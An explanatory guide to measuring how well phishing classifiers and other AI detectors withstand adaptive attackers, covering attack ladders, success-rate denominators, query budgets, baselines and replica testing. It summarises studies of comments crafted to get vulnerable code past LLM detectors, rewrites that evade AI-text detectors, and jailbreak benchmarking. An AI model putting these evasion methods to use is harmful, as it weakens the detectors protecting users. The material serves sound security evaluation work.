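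Another of their defenses deletes any comment that a separate model cannot verify from the code, and it stopped more than 97% of the comments on every detector. But the attacker wrote those comments before the researchers added the defense and could not revise them afterward. By the table's standard, this defense is still untested against an attacker who knows about it.

Suppose the mail provider measures attack success rates of 3%, 6%, 24% and 70% at the four steps. Its claim is then false, and the rise from 6% to 24% suggests that the defense works largely because attackers do not know about it. The rise from 24% to 70% roughly measures how much protection the secret parameters and the query limits provide together. To separate their effects, the tester can give the attacker the parameters but keep the query limits, or remove the limits but keep the parameters secret.

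### When a better-informed attack is weaker

A stronger attacker can always reuse a weaker one's method, so success rates should never fall as the attacker gets stronger, but measured rates sometimes do. Li and colleagues' automated search, run at their highest level of attacker access, got only 6 or 7 of 50 phishing emails (12–14%) past Jev. The forged fields described earlier, which needed no search, got up to 29% past. The samples are small, so chance could explain much of the gap. Still, a report that included only the search would have made Jev look safer against a well-informed attacker than it was against a simple forgery.

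Extra knowledge can also make a weaker attack look better than its rival. Suya and colleagues examined an image attack that used surrogate models and needed 1,242 queries on average, about half as many as a rival without surrogates. When they gave the rival the same surrogates, so that it tried evasions found on them before querying the target, it needed 117 queries.

The tester should therefore carry every attack and every successful message forward to the later steps. If a black-box attack still does better than a white-box one, Athalye and colleagues treat this as a sign that the white-box attack is not working properly. The offline part of an attack also needs enough time. Suya and colleagues raised one transfer attack's success rate from under 20% to nearly 80% by letting it run longer. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes, and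 trying any new attack on a defense already known to be weak.

### What to divide by

Suppose the provider tests 1,000 phishing messages and its system blocks 950. An attack then gets 190 of the blocked messages through. The attack success rate, which measures only what the attack changed, is 190 out of 950, or 20%. The share of all phishing that users would receive is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%, because it includes the 50 messages the system had already missed.

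Some papers call the second figure the "attack success rate". Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a language model to rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors would take it for human writing. They define success as one minus the detection rate. The four detectors caught an average of only 45% of the unaltered text, so the success rate was already 55% before any attack, and 80% against one detector. The attack raised the average to 97.6%. The fall in detection from 45% to 2.4% shows how much of that result came from the attack.

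Counting only the inputs that a system classified correctly before the attack can mislead in a different way. In the phishing experiments mentioned above, an attack succeeded on 84% of such inputs for one configuration and 44% for another. The second configuration looks much more robust, but the test excluded the 262 of its 498 inputs that it had misclassified before they were altered. A report should give the counts as well as the percentage. If an attacker cannot produce a working version of a message, that message should stay in the denominator as a failed attack.

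### Combining several attacks

Reporting an average detection rate for each attack can understate how exposed the filter is. Suppose three attacks each get a different 30 of 100 blocked messages through. The best single attack leaves 70% detected, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each message leaves only 10% detected. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the result of the best attack on each message.

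In the *ALIBI* experiments, the attacker presented the false claims in ten styles, such as a security analysis or the output of a testing tool. The most effective style worked in 85% of the cases where at least one style worked, and the best five together covered 99%. Running several attacks adds little if they are near-copies of each other.

Taking the best result of the three attacks on each message can overstate what an attacker with a limited query budget could do. If each attack needs 200 queries, trying all three on one message takes 600. To stay within a budget of 200, the tester should divide the queries among the attacks or have the attacker choose one in advance using a surrogate.

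### What a sample can rule out

If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance that it fails on all 300 independently chosen messages is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so a tester who sees no evasions in 300 trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1%. For n trials without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n at the same confidence.

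A trial is a complete attack on one message, with up to 200 queries. The messages must also be independent. If the 300 messages come from 30 campaigns, and the attacks on each campaign's messages either all succeed or all fail, the tester has only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to about 10%.

The provider claims that at most 10% of the attacker's messages get through, so it needs to measure a rate well below that. With 100 independent messages, it can support the claim at 95% confidence only if no more than 4 get through, and with 200, no more than 12. This confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for better attacks that nobody tried.

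### Success against the number of attempts

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The provider's limit on flagged messages greatly affects the attacker's chance of success. If each message has an independent 1% chance of evading the classifier, an attacker who must stop after 50 flagged messages succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

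If some messages are harder to disguise than others, an average success rate of 1% per attempt can produce far less than 87% success after 200 attempts. Suppose one message in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, but 200 attempts per message get only about 10% of the messages through. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance of success as varying from item to item. Real attempts are also rarely independent, so the tester has to measure success at several attempt limits.

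Comparing results at different budgets can produce false conclusions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines a study that compared two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first could use the best of 392 responses, while the second got only one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026), one jailbreak led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when both could use up to five responses. The researchers also changed how the first jailbreak searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

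*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the query budgets before the test and reporting results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. A suitable series for the provider would be 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, with the number of flagged queries at each point. In the *ALIBI* tests, about ten queries were enough to get more than half of the vulnerabilities past every detector, and 30 got around 90% or more past. The final rate alone would not have shown how few queries the attack needed.

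### A fair baseline

To measure the value of feedback, the tester needs a baseline attacker who doesn't use it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's baseline was one fixed comment, which got 3–17% of the vulnerabilities past the four detectors, compared with 91–100% for the adaptive attack.

Feedback doesn't account for all of that gap, because the fixed comment had one attempt, while the adaptive attack had up to 60 attempts in ten styles. The adaptive attacker also read the detector's explanation of its verdict. A fairer baseline would have been 60 varied comments written without seeing any response. For the mail provider, the equivalent baseline would be 200 rewordings written in advance and sent under the same limit on flagged messages.

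If a system's answers vary, the tester should also resend messages unchanged. Li and colleagues found that the general-purpose language models they tested changed their verdict on 4% to 8.6% of repeated inputs, so a 5% success rate against such a model may be due to this variation rather than the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a chatbot 160 harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly variable, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer judged harmful. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model, though the answers were judged by a different method.

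### Holding the false positive rate fixed

A defense can appear to stop more attacks merely because it blocks more mail. Ranganath and Ramesh avoided this by setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of 15,310 human-written texts, then keeping that threshold for every attack.

A measure that ignores the threshold could have hidden how much the attack weakened one detector. After the attack, the detector still scored a random AI text higher than a random human text 69% of the time, but it caught only 0.2% of the AI texts at the chosen threshold.

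The provider needs a large sample of legitimate mail to measure a false positive rate as low as 0.1%. Ten false positives in 10,000 messages would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 false positives in 100,000 messages, the range narrows to roughly 0.08–0.12%. If the provider adds a similarity check, it must also count the legitimate mail that the check blocks as false positives.

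### Whether the messages still work

Automated judges of success can be badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that a jailbreak that translated requests into less common languages had a 96% success rate when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were useful. For one chatbot, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English.

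The error can be large even if the judge is usually right. Suppose an automated checker accepts 90% of the messages that still work as phishing and 10% of those that do not. If an attack produces a working evasion for 5% of blocked messages and a useless one for the rest, the checker reports

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%.

An attack that generates many candidates makes this worse, because it has more chances to find a message the checker wrongly accepts.

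Similarity scores are a poor substitute for reading the message. The rewrites in *StealthRL* scored 0.90 out of 1 on a common measure of similar meaning, but 0.32 on a stricter test of whether the original and the rewrite each imply the other. Ordinary paraphrases scored 0.97 on the stricter test. Another language model, rather than people, judged the quality of the rewrites.

For phishing, people should check at least a sample of the evasions. In a useful design, Yuan and colleagues showed participants the pages in random order, never showed anyone the same brand twice and included an attention check. Participants who said they often visited a brand's site were worse at spotting imitations of it, so a panel of security staff or expert users may not represent the people at risk.

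A panel can judge whether a message still makes its request clearly and credibly, but not how many recipients would comply. According to *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025), most studies assess whether generated text resembles plausible phishing, and fewer measure clicks, disclosed information or payments. If 40 of 200 previously blocked messages get through and the panel finds that 30 of those still make their request clearly and credibly, the provider should report both rates, 20% and 15%.

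### A replica or the live system

A replica is a private copy of the classifier and as much of the surrounding system as the provider can reproduce. The tester can keep the model version constant, repeat an attack from the same starting point and log every score, even if the simulated attacker sees only whether a message was delivered or blocked. The tester can also run all four steps of the ladder on a replica without any user receiving a phishing message.

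A replica's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Wu and Nita-Rotaru assumed a locally deployed detector with no rate limits or abuse detection. A mail replica may also lack real sender reputation, filtering adapted to each user, delayed removal of messages and customers' settings. These omissions usually make the attacker's task easier, but they can make it harder. For example, a customer's rule might let through mail that the replica would block.

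An authorized test of the live system includes these parts but gives the tester less control. The provider may update the model halfway through, and the tester often can't tell which component blocked a message. If the provider exempts test accounts from its penalties, they no longer behave like an attacker's accounts. A harmless test link has no history of fraud, so the test provides little evidence of how quickly blocklists would catch a real one. The query limit also prevents the tester from running hundreds of complete attacks.

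It therefore makes sense to run the ladder on a replica and check the replica with a small live test. The tester sends the same messages to both systems and compares the outcomes. If the replica delivers 50 of them and the live system delivers only 20 of those 50, the success rates measured on the replica are probably higher than an attacker would get against the live system. If the live system delivers messages that the replica blocked, it has a weakness that the replica lacks.

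The tester has duties to the provider and its users:

- Get written permission from the provider that covers the accounts, dates and number of messages, and names someone who can stop the test. A customer's consent does not automatically extend to the provider's servers.
- Send messages only to mailboxes that the testers control, with links to a harmless page that collects nothing.
- Give the provider a list of the test messages, so that it can keep them out of its training data and reputation scores.
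- Protect the real mail used to measure false positives, and obtain consent from anyone who takes part in a user study.
- Report evasions to the provider privately, allow time for a fix, and leave working messages out of any publication.

### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense can satisfy every item on their own checklist, and that following it without thought is likely to do harm. The same applies to this shorter list for phishing classifiers. A report should state:

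- the claim, with the attacker's goal, permitted changes, knowledge, feedback and query limits, and the evidence for each number
- the version tested, the dates, and whether the provider retrained it during the test
- the parts of the deployed system that were present, and whether the test used a replica or the live service
- the false positive rate, and the number and source of the legitimate messages behind it
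- the number of phishing messages tested, how many campaigns they came from, and how many the system caught before the attack
- every attack tried, with its settings, and the results for each step of the ladder
- the best result per message within the budget, with a confidence interval
- success at several query budgets, with total and flagged queries
- the results for unchanged messages and for an attacker without feedback
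- how people checked that the evasions still worked, and how many passed
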